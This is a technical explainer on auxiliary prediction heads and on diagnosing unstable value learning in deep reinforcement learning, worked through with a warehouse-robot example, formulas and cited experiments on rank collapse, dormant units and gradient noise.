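# Auxiliary prediction heads for value learning and safety-relevant features in reinforcement learning

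## How value learning works with a shared encoder and extra heads

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Many agents estimate their future reward, and those that work from camera images or other raw sensor data usually do this with a neural network. The network's early layers, called the encoder, turn each observation into a list of numbers called features. A small output network, called a head, computes the estimate from these features. An auxiliary head is an extra head on the same encoder. Engineers train it to predict something other than future reward, such as the distance to the nearest wall, in the hope that features good enough to predict the distance will also help the agent predict its reward.

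Here, "value learning" means only estimating future reward, whereas in writing on AI alignment it often means teaching a machine what people care about. A state with a high value in the reward sense can still be obviously dangerous.

### A robot that earns reward only for deliveries

For example, a warehouse robot might carry parcels from a loading bay to a packing station. It earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. On the way it can hit hazards such as pallets that stick out into the aisle, a wet patch, or forklifts that cross without warning. When it hits one, the reward is still 0, and the robot loses a few steps backing away and starting again.

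The state is the whole situation at one time step, including where the robot, the parcel and the forklifts are. An action is something the robot can do next, such as drive forward or turn. The policy is the robot's rule for choosing actions. In practice the robot never has access to the state itself, only to an observation such as one camera image, which may miss the forklift behind the shelf. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) treats this as the normal case. It is a large part of why the encoder matters, because the policy and the value estimate can use only what the encoder extracts from the observations.

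The quantity that the robot tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that completes its delivery on the fourth step from now has a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. If it clips a pallet and loses three steps, the delivery comes on the seventh step and the return drops to 0.9⁶, about 0.531. A collision affects the return only through this delay, so a robot that scraped a forklift without losing any time would have the same return as one that kept clear. A separate cost signal could record the scrape.

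Runs differ, because forklifts move unpredictably and the robot itself sometimes tries random actions. The value function is the average return from a state when the agent follows a given policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

Suppose the robot is four steps from the station and, under its current policy, clips the pallet in one run out of four. The value of that state is 0.75 × 0.729 + 0.25 × 0.531, or about 0.68. The related action-value function, Q(s, a), is the average return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent with accurate estimates of these values can choose the action with the highest value.

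### One update in numbers

The robot does not know these averages. It could wait until the end of each run and compare its estimate with the return it actually got. Most agents use a shortcut known as bootstrapping, in which the agent's own estimate for the next state stands in for all the rewards that have not arrived yet. The training target for the current state is then

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1})$$

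and the gap between this bootstrapped target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference error, δ.

Suppose the network's estimate for the robot's current state is 0.50. The robot drives forward, receives no reward, and arrives in a state with an estimate of 0.70. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, so δ = 0.13. With a table of values, one per state, and a learning rate of 0.1, the agent would raise the entry from 0.50 to 0.513. The target is partly a guess. If the robot never collides on the last stretch, the true values of the two states are 0.729 and 0.81, so a target of 0.63 is too low. The method relies only on the target being closer to the truth than the old estimate, as 0.63 is here.

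Solid information enters only at the delivery, where the reward is real and no future remains to estimate. If every entry in the table starts at 0, the targets are 0 as well, and nothing changes until the robot happens upon the station. That first delivery lifts the entry for the last state before the station to 0.1. On the next run along the same route, the entry one step further back has a target of 0.09 and rises to 0.009. Value seeps backwards from the station, slowly. An agent can speed this up by adding together n real rewards before it bootstraps. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, train their agent's value head on an n-step target of this kind:

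$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n})$$

With n = 4, one successful run from four steps away immediately gives a target of 0.729. However, the target varies more by chance because it includes more steps of real experience.

No table can hold an entry for every possible camera image, so the agent uses a neural network to estimate values. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are numbers, to shrink the squared gap between estimate and target, treating the target as a constant. Changing the weights for one image also changes the estimates for all the others, including the estimate inside the target. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that errors can build up and spread this way, which can make learning slow or unstable.

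### What each loss changes

Now give the robot's network an auxiliary head that predicts the distance to the nearest obstacle. The encoder, with weights θ, turns the observation into features. The value head, with weights w, turns the features into a value estimate. The auxiliary head, with weights u, turns the same features into a distance. Training minimises one total loss:

$$L = L_{\text{value}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$$

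L_value is the squared error of the value estimate against its bootstrapped target, and L_aux is the error of the distance prediction against the measured distance. The auxiliary weight λ sets how much the distance error counts. With several auxiliary heads, as Echchahed and Castro write it, each head has its own parameters and its own λ, and the weighted losses simply add up. (They use "auxiliary loss" more broadly, for any extra term that an agent optimises together with its main objective. Here it always means the error of an auxiliary head.)

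A small example worked by hand shows which weights each error changes. The observation is a single number x, and each part of the network is a single multiplication. The feature is θx, the value estimate is w times the feature, and the distance estimate is u times the feature. With x = 1, θ = 0.5, w = 1 and u = 2, the value estimate is 0.50, as before, and the distance estimate is 1.0 metre. The value target is again 0.63. A range sensor measures 1.5 metres, so the distance error is 0.5. Each loss is half the squared error, λ is 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. One step of gradient descent, which moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, does the following.

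| Weight | Change from the value loss | Change from the auxiliary loss | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, θ | +0.013 | +0.010 | 0.523 |
| Value head, w | +0.0065 | none | 1.0065 |
| Auxiliary head, u | none | +0.0025 | 2.0025 |

Both errors update the shared encoder, but only the value error updates the value head and only the distance error updates the auxiliary head. The distance error still affects the value estimate by changing the encoder's features. The estimate for this observation is now 0.526, whereas it would have been 0.516 without the auxiliary head.

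In this example, the auxiliary gradient moved the value estimate in the right direction, but only because of the numbers chosen. If the sensor had measured 0.5 metres instead of 1.5, the auxiliary gradient would have pushed θ down by 0.010 while the value gradient pushed it up by 0.013. The new value estimate would have been 0.506, and most of the learning from that step would have been lost. The total loss doesn't guarantee that the two gradients agree, and only λ controls how much a disagreement affects the value estimate.

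The toy network also shows how an update can move its own target. Let the next observation be x = 1.4, which gives the next state an estimate of 0.70. The update raises that estimate to 0.737, which raises the target from 0.63 to 0.663. The gap that the update was meant to close therefore widens slightly, from 0.130 to 0.137. Without the auxiliary head it would still have widened, to 0.134. In a full-sized agent, updates from other transitions, especially the deliveries themselves, can correct the estimates. The distance head's target does not move when the network is updated, because a range sensor's reading does not depend on the network's weights.

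Another reason to expect an auxiliary head to help is that the robot rarely earns a reward. Before the first delivery, the value loss gives the encoder almost no information, while the distance loss supplies an error at every step. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal distinguish two ways such dense gradients might help. The encoder may learn the same features sooner, or it may learn different and better ones. They add that auxiliary tasks have both helped and hindered agents, and that researchers do not yet understand well which tasks help.

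Many agents also have a policy head, which turns features into action probabilities. These are called actor-critic agents, and the policy head's loss can also help train the shared encoder. GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models, compares rewards within a group of attempts and has no value function, so there is no value head for an auxiliary head to help.

### Throwing the head away

Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal define an auxiliary task as one whose sole purpose is to supply extra gradients to the encoder. An engineer can therefore delete the auxiliary head once training ends. The robot's value estimates stay exactly the same, because the value head takes only the features as input, not the predicted distance. Deleting the head can remove many weights. In their experiments, the auxiliary head output whole images of 64 × 112 pixels in three colours, so its last layer alone held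 about 11 million weights, while the value head in the same network had a single output.

The head can be discarded after training, so the source of its targets is needed only during training. The warehouse could fit range sensors to a few training robots and send out the rest with only cameras. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, used the same approach in medicine. He wanted a network to rank pneumonia patients by their risk of dying, using 30 measurements available before admission. His records also held 35 laboratory results, but hospitals usually obtain those only after admitting a patient, too late to help with the decision to admit. So he made the laboratory results extra outputs instead of inputs. The error rate fell at all five risk cut-offs he tried, though only three of the differences were statistically significant.

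Some designs do not allow the deletion. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, describes an agent that learns to predict its opponents' moves and multiplies the features behind those predictions into its own policy and value computation, so removing that branch would break the agent. An engineer may also want to keep a head for its output, for instance to stop the robot whenever the predicted distance falls below half a metre. The accuracy of the prediction then matters in its own right, which it does not when the head only shapes features.

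### An auxiliary loss is not an auxiliary reward

The engineer could instead use the distance sensor to change the reward, adding a bonus of, say, 0.1 for every step the robot spends more than a metre from any obstacle. The last four steps to the station run between shelves and earn no bonus, so finishing the delivery is worth 0.729. Parking on the open floor earns 0.1 at every step forever, which gives a return of 1 at γ = 0.9, so the best policy under the new reward is to stand still there with the parcel.

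The auxiliary loss cannot produce that result in the same way, because it doesn't change the reward. The robot is still rewarded only for deliveries, so the best policy stays the same. A badly chosen auxiliary loss can still spoil the features, and the robot may then behave worse and gather different experience to learn from. In that case the robot fails to learn the intended task, whereas with the bonus it would have learned its task well but the engineer would have set the wrong one.

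The literature sometimes uses "reward" for what this section calls an auxiliary loss. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) trained extra heads on "pseudo-rewards", such as how much the pixels change in one patch of the screen. Each head learned action values for its own pseudo-reward, but the agent never acted on those values. The heads served only to develop the features, so their losses were auxiliary. A signal is a reward, whatever its name, if it enters the target of the value function that guides behaviour. This separation was useful in practice for another of the agent's heads, which predicted the next immediate reward. Because rewards were rare, the researchers chose that head's training examples so that half of them contained one. Sampling the value function's training data this way would have skewed its estimates, but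 the reward predictor was used only to shape features, so skewing its data was acceptable.

### Where the idea came from

Extra outputs are older than deep reinforcement learning. In 1990 Suddarth and Kergosien gave neural networks additional outputs as "hints" about the rule they should learn. According to RBC Borealis, the hints effectively removed local minima, where training gets stuck, from a minimal network. Caruana, who credits them, generalized the idea into multitask learning, in which several related tasks train a shared hidden layer. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) used general value functions to widen the range of things an agent could predict. These functions still predict returns, but replace the reward with any signal the designer chooses. If the signal is 1 for every move of a game, for example, the "value" is the number of moves left. In slides for a 2025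 university course, Marlos Machado calls these functions perhaps the clearest early instance of the auxiliary-task idea. That description fits Horde's predictions but not its network, because each prediction had its own weights on top of fixed features and so could not improve the features for the others. Agents that learned features for both the main task and extra ones became prominent in 2016. Lample and Chaplot trained an agent to predict facts about a video game, such as whether an enemy was on the screen, and Mirowski and colleagues trained one to predict depth while it navigated 3D mazes. Jaderberg and colleagues, who cite both, combined several auxiliary tasks in a single agent called UNREAL, which learned faster than the same agent without them.

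## Finding out why value learning is unstable

UNREAL's auxiliary heads helped it learn faster, but a head can fix only some of the problems that limit an agent. Suppose the warehouse robot's delivery rate climbs to 40%, fluctuates and then falls. The cause could be random returns, value estimates that grow because they are trained on one another, an encoder that no longer distinguishes between images, or one failed run in an average of five. The learning curve alone can't distinguish these causes, so an engineer has to log other quantities too, most of which take little computation.

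### Noisy returns and moving targets

Returns from the same state can vary by chance, even when learning is working correctly. In the earlier example, the robot four steps from the station had a return of 0.729 in three runs out of four and 0.531 in the fourth. Their standard deviation is about 0.086, so even a perfect value estimate would have an average squared error of 0.0074 against them. An engineer can measure this minimum error by freezing the policy and starting many runs from the same state. If the error against full returns settles near the minimum, the remaining error is due to chance, but an error far above it needs another explanation.

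One possible cause of instability is the bootstrapped target. In the toy network, a single update raised its own target from 0.63 to 0.663. When such increases exceed the corrections from real rewards, the estimates keep growing. This growth can be detected by logging the average size of the action values, |Q|, and comparing it with the largest return the task allows. The warehouse robot earns one reward of 1 per run, so no state can be worth more than 1, and an average estimate of 3 is wrong under any policy. In a task that gives a reward of up to 1 at every step, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9.

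This growth is visible long before a run breaks down. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained Soft Actor-Critic, an agent that learns from a store of past experience, on simulated walking robots. They used a deliberately fragile set-up, with four updates per step of experience and a very wide critic (the network that estimates values) without normalisation. A guard stopped any run whose critic loss passed 10⁸ or whose average |Q| passed 10⁶. Within 80,000 steps, it stopped 31 of 64 runs on the two-legged Walker2d and 11 of 32 on the four-legged Ant. When a run that was later stopped was compared with one that was not, the stopped run had the steeper slope of log₁₀|Q| between steps 5,000 and 15,000 about 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% on Ant. At step 15,000, |Q| in the typical run that was later stopped still had to grow more than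 a hundredfold to trigger the guard. The 78% figure for Walker2d needs some caution, because |Q| was still climbing in 30 of the 33 runs that were not stopped when the training budget ran out.

### Measuring effective rank

The value head can respond to a pallet only if the encoder's features differ between a clear aisle and a blocked one. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the features use. To compute it, an engineer passes a fixed batch of observations through the encoder and writes the features of each as one row of a matrix Φ. The singular values of Φ, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, give the strength of each independent direction. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the effective rank as

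$$\text{srank}_\delta(\Phi) = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\right\}$$

where d is the number of features. With their δ of 0.01, this is the smallest number of directions that together hold 99% of the total strength.

Take four images of the warehouse: the loading bay with a clear aisle, the loading bay with a pallet in the way, and the same two views near the station. An encoder with three features might give

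$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 3 & 1.5 & -0.5 \\ 3 & -1.5 & 0.5 \\ 3 & -1.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first feature is the same everywhere, the second depends on the robot's position, and the third depends on the pallet. The columns are at right angles to each other, so the singular values are their lengths: 6, 3 and 1. The two largest make up only 90% of the total, so the effective rank is 3. If training shrinks the second column to ±0.02 and the third to ±0.005, the singular values become 6, 0.04 and 0.01. The first alone then makes up 99.2% of the total, and the effective rank is 1. Clear and blocked aisles still differ in the third feature, but only by 0.01. To express a difference of 0.2 in value, the value head would need a weight of 20 on that feature, up from 0.2.

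Other formulas behave differently. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) divides each singular value by the total to get shares pᵢ and computes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). This gives 2.45 for the first matrix and 1.05 for the second, and it changes smoothly instead of in whole steps. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) divides Φ by the square root of the number of observations and counts the singular values above a fixed threshold. This count also detects when all features fade to zero together. If every entry of the first matrix shrinks a thousandfold, srank is still 3, but the number of scaled singular values above 0.01 drops from 3 to 0. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) compared several such measures and found that their values differ widely but often rise and fall together.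 An engineer should therefore pick one formula and track how its value changes, without comparing it with ranks from another paper.

### Why value networks lose rank

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN, a deep network that learns action values, on recorded Atari gameplay. After an initial period of learning, the effective rank fell steeply, often leaving only 20 to 100 of the 512 possible directions in use. The agent's scores generally fell too. When agents collected their own data, more updates per step of experience made the rank fall sooner.

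To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time. The decline continued when they started each round of fitting with a fresh network, and when they evaluated a single fixed policy. When they trained the network on complete observed returns, without bootstrapping, the rank held up. They argue that gradient descent tends towards solutions that use few directions, and that with bootstrapping each solution supplies the targets for the next, so small losses of rank compound. An engineer can run a similar test by training a copy of the value network on full returns from the same runs. If its rank holds up while the original's falls, the bootstrapped targets are the likely cause.

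Lyle and colleagues more directly measured a related fault, a network's loss of capacity to learn new targets. They copied a network at different points in training and trained each copy for 50,000 steps to imitate the outputs of a randomly initialised network. A larger error in later copies means the network is losing this capacity. Three kinds of Atari agent got modestly worse at this test in most games. Networks trained to fit 30 random targets in a row on images of handwritten digits also got worse, except very large ones (about a million parameters for 1,000 images), which got better.

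When rewards are rare, the value loss can be misleadingly low. Until the agent receives its first reward, a network that outputs zero for every image fits its targets perfectly, so its features need not distinguish between images. Two signs of this problem are that very few training batches contain any reward and that the features have a low effective rank from early in training. Lyle and colleagues found higher rank in Pong, where points are frequent, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where they are very rare. In a version of Pong with rarer rewards, one unlucky agent began to improve only after its features had recovered from collapse. High rank did not guarantee good scores, but agents with low rank mostly scored below half the human average.

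### Heads that keep features apart

Their remedy, called InFeR, is an unusual set of auxiliary heads. They attached 10 linear heads to the features and trained each to keep reproducing the output it gave before training began, scaled up by a factor β of 100:

$$L_{\text{InFeR}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(g_i(x;\theta)-\beta\, g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\right]$$

Here gᵢ is the output of head i, θ is the current weights and θ₀ is the initial weights. The targets are random functions of the screen and contain no information about rewards or game rules, but the heads still improved Rainbow, a strong successor of DQN, on balance across 57 Atari games, with a large gain on Montezuma's Revenge. They slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids and Jamesbond, probably because the constraint left the network too little freedom. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this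 slowdown, and sometimes eliminated or reversed it.

Giving the value head the features of a separate random network as extra inputs did not help, so the benefit of InFeR comes from how its heads affect the encoder's training. A better score after adding a distance head therefore does not show that the robot needed to learn about distance.

Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, tested a head whose targets do describe the environment. Their agent searched an 8 × 8 grid for a hidden reward while an extra head predicted the encoder's own features at the next time step, which is latent self-prediction. An encoder could make this prediction trivial by giving every position the same features, so a second loss term pushed the features of randomly chosen observations apart. Across 45 random seeds, agents with a large enough encoder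 output learned the task with or without the extra losses, but they learned faster with prediction. Prediction also let agents learn with fewer encoder features than they otherwise needed, while the second loss term alone did not. It left fewer units silent and made the features of different positions less alike. The benefit disappeared as the agent's moves became more random.

### Inactive units and the collapse of a policy

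Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every image, the unit passes no gradient back, so neither the value loss nor an auxiliary loss can adjust its incoming weights. Only a change in earlier layers can make it active again. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) credits Sokar and colleagues (2023) with first identifying the gradual spread of such dormant units in reinforcement learning. Their remedy, ReDo, repeatedly detects and recycles these units during training.

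Moalla and colleagues studied what happens when nearly all units in a layer become inactive. They trained PPO, a method that makes several passes over each batch of experience before collecting new data, and mostly used separate networks for the policy and the values. The rank of the policy network declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight MuJoCo settings (four simulated robots, each with two kinds of unit). The policy network does not learn from bootstrapped targets of its own, so bootstrapping is not the only cause of declining rank. Before the rank declined, the numbers going into the last hidden layer's units grew. More passes per batch accelerated both changes. Performance eventually collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks.

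To prevent sudden changes, PPO stops pushing up the probability of an action in a given state once that probability has moved too far. This limit applies to each state separately, so it works only if updates for one state have little effect on others. When all features point in the same direction, an update for one state also changes the policy in others. If the one surviving feature is twice as large for image B as for image A, an update that raises an action's score by 0.1 for A raises it by 0.2 for B, even after PPO has stopped B's own updates. Once collapse was complete, the policy chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. An engineer who logs only the policy's randomness could mistake this for healthy exploration, so it helps to also log how much the action probabilities vary between states.

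The same study also tested whether values and policy should share an encoder. In two games with frequent rewards, sharing reduced the worst failures. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the value network lost its rank and caused the policy to collapse. To check that reward frequency was responsible, the researchers hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, where sharing had helped, and sharing became harmful there too. The most consistent improvement came from a loss called PFO, which penalises changes in the last hidden layer's inputs since the agent collected the current batch. PFO prevented collapse in both of the frequent-reward games for which the study reports its effects in detail.

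### How much a falling rank tells an engineer

Results from 2026 make rank and dormancy look less reliable as warnings. Bu and colleagues ran 16 updates per step on HalfCheetah, another simulated robot. More than three quarters of the critic's units went dormant and the rank fell, yet returns kept rising, |Q| stayed in the hundreds, and the guard stopped no run. On Walker2d and Ant, the share of dormant units at step 15,000 predicted later failure no better than chance. In those two environments, a fall in rank from the peak it reached after learning had started was about as good a predictor of failure as growth in |Q|, and the two changes appeared at about the same time. A drop in rank at the very start of learning did not necessarily lead to failure.

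This seems to conflict with the PPO policies, which did not recover. The difference may be one of degree, because a quarter of a layer with 2,048 units is still about 500 units, while the collapsed policies had almost none. A high rank also doesn't prove that a network is healthy. In *PRIME* (2026), a study of drones that provide emergency communications, the baseline agents had 40–45% dormant units and a higher rank than the improved agents (9–10 against about 7), but their policies were no better. The paper attributes the higher rank to noisy activity in dormant units, which inflates the measure. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) lists earlier counterexamples for rank, dormancy and weight size. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that high rank early in training coincided with faster learning on a small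 version of Breakout, but adds that the experiment cannot show which caused the other.

Averaging over all states can also hide differences between them that matter. Tommaselli and colleagues compared two kinds of network for walking robots by measuring the effective rank of how their actions respond to small changes in the observations. Over all states, the two were nearly equal, at 9.77 and 9.85. But one network's rank was 1.36 higher when most feet were in the air than when most were on the ground, while the other's barely changed. For the warehouse robot, it would make sense to compute rank separately on images with a hazard nearby, since thousands of images of open floor would otherwise dominate the result.

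Falling rank alongside other bad signs is some reason to act early. *Force without transmission* (2026) studied very deep networks that lost rank after their skip connections were weakened. None of six treatments, including extra losses on the features, restored the rank in any of 10 cases. Typical value networks may not collapse in this way, but the same difficulty would arise wherever gradients can no longer reach the layers that need to change.

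### Runs that fail on some seeds only

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) asked in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* why agents that differ only in their random seed get such different scores. This variance between seeds is different from gradient variance, which is variance across batches within one run. They trained DrQ-v2, an agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images, on the five tasks with the highest relative variance, using 40 seeds per task. On the walking task, most runs did well and a few never learned at all. An average curve with a shaded band hides this split, so an engineer should plot every run.

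They then ruled out several explanations. Pairs of runs with the same initial weights and early experience, but otherwise independent randomness, had almost uncorrelated scores. Replacing some of a good policy's actions with random ones reduced its reward only gradually, so the tasks did not require perfect behaviour. They also tested whether better features would help, which is the test most relevant to auxiliary heads. Starting with a pretrained encoder lowered the average standard deviation of the scores only from 181.0 to 174.2. A self-supervised auxiliary loss gave 174.1 when used for the first 20,000 steps, but 219.5 when used for 10,000.

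The failed runs had saturated actions. DrQ-v2 passes its raw action through the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. At a raw action of 1 the slope of tanh is 0.42, but at 5 it is only 0.00018, so almost no gradient gets through and the policy stops learning. The signs of saturation are actions with an average size near 1 and a tiny policy gradient. Scaling the policy's last hidden features to a fixed length reduced the average standard deviation to 84.1, and on the walking task from 350.1 to 8.0. Scaling the critic's features as well gave a slightly higher standard deviation, 92.3, but raised the average score from 404.8 to 568.2. The final agent also kept the self-supervised auxiliary loss on throughout training, which helped on tasks with rare rewards. Its standard deviation across 21 tasks was less than a third of the original agent's.

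### Changing the loss or the network instead

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) replaces the value head's usual squared error with a classification loss. It divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the network to predict a probability for each bin. The value estimate is the average of this predicted distribution. The best version in the paper, HL-Gauss, spreads the target over neighbouring bins in a bell curve. With bins 0.1 wide and the recommended spread, the robot's target of 0.63 puts about 48% on the bin from 0.6 to 0.7, 30% on the one below, 16% on the one above and the rest further out.

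This change improved DQN across 60 Atari games, and its advantage depended on the faults described above. As random noise was added to stored rewards, HL-Gauss lost performance more slowly than squared error. Without the usual random repetition of actions in Atari, the two losses performed about equally. Most of the advantage also disappeared when evaluating a fixed policy, where policy changes no longer shift the targets. Frozen features learned with HL-Gauss were also better for learning a new policy than those learned with squared error. Using the same bins with a squared error gave no gain, so the loss itself matters. An engineer with noisy returns or a changing policy can therefore try this loss before adding an auxiliary head.

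Larger networks are a less dependable remedy. They helped in Lyle and colleagues' digit experiment, but on variants of Asteroids, networks with a squared error got much worse beyond a moderate size, while those with HL-Gauss improved slightly. Bu and colleagues' critics with 2,048 units per layer often diverged even with batches of 2,048 examples. A standard critic with 256 units and batches of 256 kept |Q| bounded on Walker2d over 40,000 steps, even with 16 updates per step. Width and batch size both differ in this comparison, so it cannot separate their effects, but it shows that a large batch does not prevent divergence. Averaging over more examples reduces chance errors but not errors shared by all the targets.

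There is better evidence that normalisation inside the critic helps prevent divergence. With LayerNorm, which rescales the activity within a layer, none of 32 Walker2d runs set off the guard, compared with 17 of 32 without it. However, the median return was lower with LayerNorm. Kumar and colleagues instead penalised the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values of the features. On small stored datasets, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 Atari games, by a median of 74.5%. When agents collected their own data, the penalty raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%.

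| Fault | Reading that points to it | Remedy with the best evidence | Is an auxiliary head the first choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy returns | With the policy frozen, value error settles near the natural spread of returns | Classification loss (Farebrother and colleagues) | No |
| Moving bootstrapped targets | Action values climb steadily on a log scale or exceed the largest possible return | LayerNorm in the critic, with a possible loss of return (Bu and colleagues); classification loss if a changing policy moves the targets | No |
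| Sparse reward | Few batches contain reward; value loss and rank are both low | Heads that preserve initial outputs (Lyle and colleagues) | Yes |
| Loss of effective rank | Rank falls after learning has started, and the network fits new targets less well | Singular-value penalty on stored data (Kumar and colleagues); PFO for PPO (Moalla and colleagues) | Only with a small encoder and a predictable environment |
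| Inactive units | Most units are silent for every input, and outputs barely differ between states | PFO for PPO; periodic resets of the critic, which helped on all six paired HalfCheetah seeds (Bu and colleagues) | No |
| Failure on some seeds | A few runs stay flat, with actions near their limits and tiny policy gradients | Scaling the last hidden features to a fixed length (Bjorck and colleagues) | No |

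## When an auxiliary loss reduces gradient noise

When returns are noisy, changing the value loss is a better first step than adding an auxiliary head, although noise reduction is a common argument for adding one. In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) trained one representation of intensive-care patients both to choose sepsis treatments and to predict later deaths in hospital. They report that learning the two tasks together improved both, and they credit the prediction task's "more direct, less noisy" signal, but they don't measure gradient noise in the main text. Their explanation also mixes two claims. It is often plausible that the prediction task's own gradient is less noisy, but adding that gradient does not necessarily make the encoder's update less noisy.

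### Adding a gradient adds its noise

Each batch gives the encoder one gradient from the value loss, g_v, and one from the auxiliary loss, g_a. Both scatter around their averages from batch to batch, with variances σ_v² and σ_a². The encoder's update uses g_v + λg_a, which has the variance

$$\sigma_v^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_a^2 + 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(g_v, g_a)$$

If the two gradients are independent, the last term is zero and the total is σ_v² + λ²σ_a². This is never smaller than σ_v², so adding an independent auxiliary gradient can't reduce the noise, even if its own variance is small. With σ_v² = 9 and σ_a² = 1, for example, the total is 9.01 at λ = 0.1 and 10 at λ = 1.

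In practice both losses often use the same batch, so their gradients may be correlated. The variance of the sum falls if their covariance is negative and rises if it is positive. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on policies for continuous control, adds two loss gradients on one policy network and wrongly states that their positive covariance reduces the total variance. It reports an average cosine similarity of 0.63 between the gradients when both use the same random noise, against 0.07 with independent noise. The similarity may still be useful, because a step along the sum makes more progress when the two gradients point the same way.

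The common claim leaves out how much progress the average update makes on the value loss. Suppose the average value gradient has length 1 and the variance is 9, so the ratio of squared signal to variance is about 0.11. Adding an auxiliary gradient at λ = 1 whose average has the same length and direction doubles the signal but raises the variance only to 10, so the ratio improves to 0.40. If the average auxiliary gradient is instead at right angles to the value gradient, the signal along the value gradient stays at 1 and the ratio drops to 0.10. If it points the opposite way, the signal is zero and the average update makes no progress on the value loss.

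### The error of a weighted average

The other way to rescue the claim is to treat the auxiliary gradient as a second, biased estimate of the value gradient. Let G be the value gradient averaged over all possible batches. Then g_v = G + e_v and g_a = G + b + e_a, where e_v and e_a are independent errors that average zero, and b is the gradient bias of the auxiliary gradient. A weighted average with weight w on the value gradient misses G by

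$$w\,e_v + (1-w)(e_a + b)$$

Squaring this and averaging over batches removes the cross terms and leaves the mean squared error:

$$E(w) = w^2\sigma_v^2 + (1-w)^2(\sigma_a^2 + b^2)$$

The error is smallest where its slope, 2wσ_v² − 2(1−w)(σ_a² + b²), is zero:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + b^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_a^2 + b^2}$$

Substituting w* into E(w) gives w*σ_v², so w* is also the fraction of the original error that remains. The sum g_v + λg_a points in the same direction as the weighted average with w = 1/(1+λ), so the best auxiliary weight λ is σ_v²/(σ_a² + b²).

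| Case | σ_v² | σ_a² | b² | Best w | Matching λ | Error, value gradient alone | Error, best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bias | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Large bias | 9 | 1 | 90 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Small bias, batch 100 times larger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.957 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.086 |

The average removes three quarters of the error when the bias is small, but only 9% when it is large. A badly chosen weight can make the error much worse: keeping w = 0.25 when b² is 90 gives an error of 51.75. At that weight, the average has a lower error than the value gradient alone only when b² is below 14. In the last row, the larger batch divides both variances by 100 but leaves the bias unchanged, so adding the auxiliary gradient barely reduces the error. An engineer who can use large batches therefore has little reason to add a head just to reduce noise.

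The first row also shows how the variance can rise while the error falls. At λ = 3, the sum has a variance of 18, twice that of the value gradient. The weighted average is the sum divided by four, so its variance is 16 times smaller, at 1.125. To get the same benefit from the sum in plain gradient descent, the engineer has to divide the learning rate by four.

### What the simple model leaves out

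The model treats a gradient as a single number. For a whole encoder, σ² becomes the sum of the gradient's variances over all the encoder's weights, and b² becomes the squared length of the bias vector. *Causal Effect Estimation from Observational and Interventional Data* (Kladny, von Kügelgen et al., 2023) derives the same best w in this vector form for a statistical problem with the same structure, combining a small unbiased experiment with a large biased set of records. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour et al., 2022) gives the version for correlated errors. In the small-bias case, a covariance of 1 lowers the best w from 0.25 to 0.20 and raises the remaining error from 2.25 to 2.6.

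A more serious problem is that a smaller error does not guarantee a better update. Suppose again that the average value gradient has length 1. An auxiliary gradient of equal length at right angles to it has b² = 2, as in the small-bias case. It contains no information about which direction reduces the value loss. Adding it still cuts the error in the model from 9 to 2.25, because the noisy value gradient gets a smaller weight, but it also lowers the ratio of squared signal to variance from 0.11 to 0.06. Making no update at all would give an even smaller error of 1. A run with a lower learning rate and no auxiliary head is therefore a necessary comparison.

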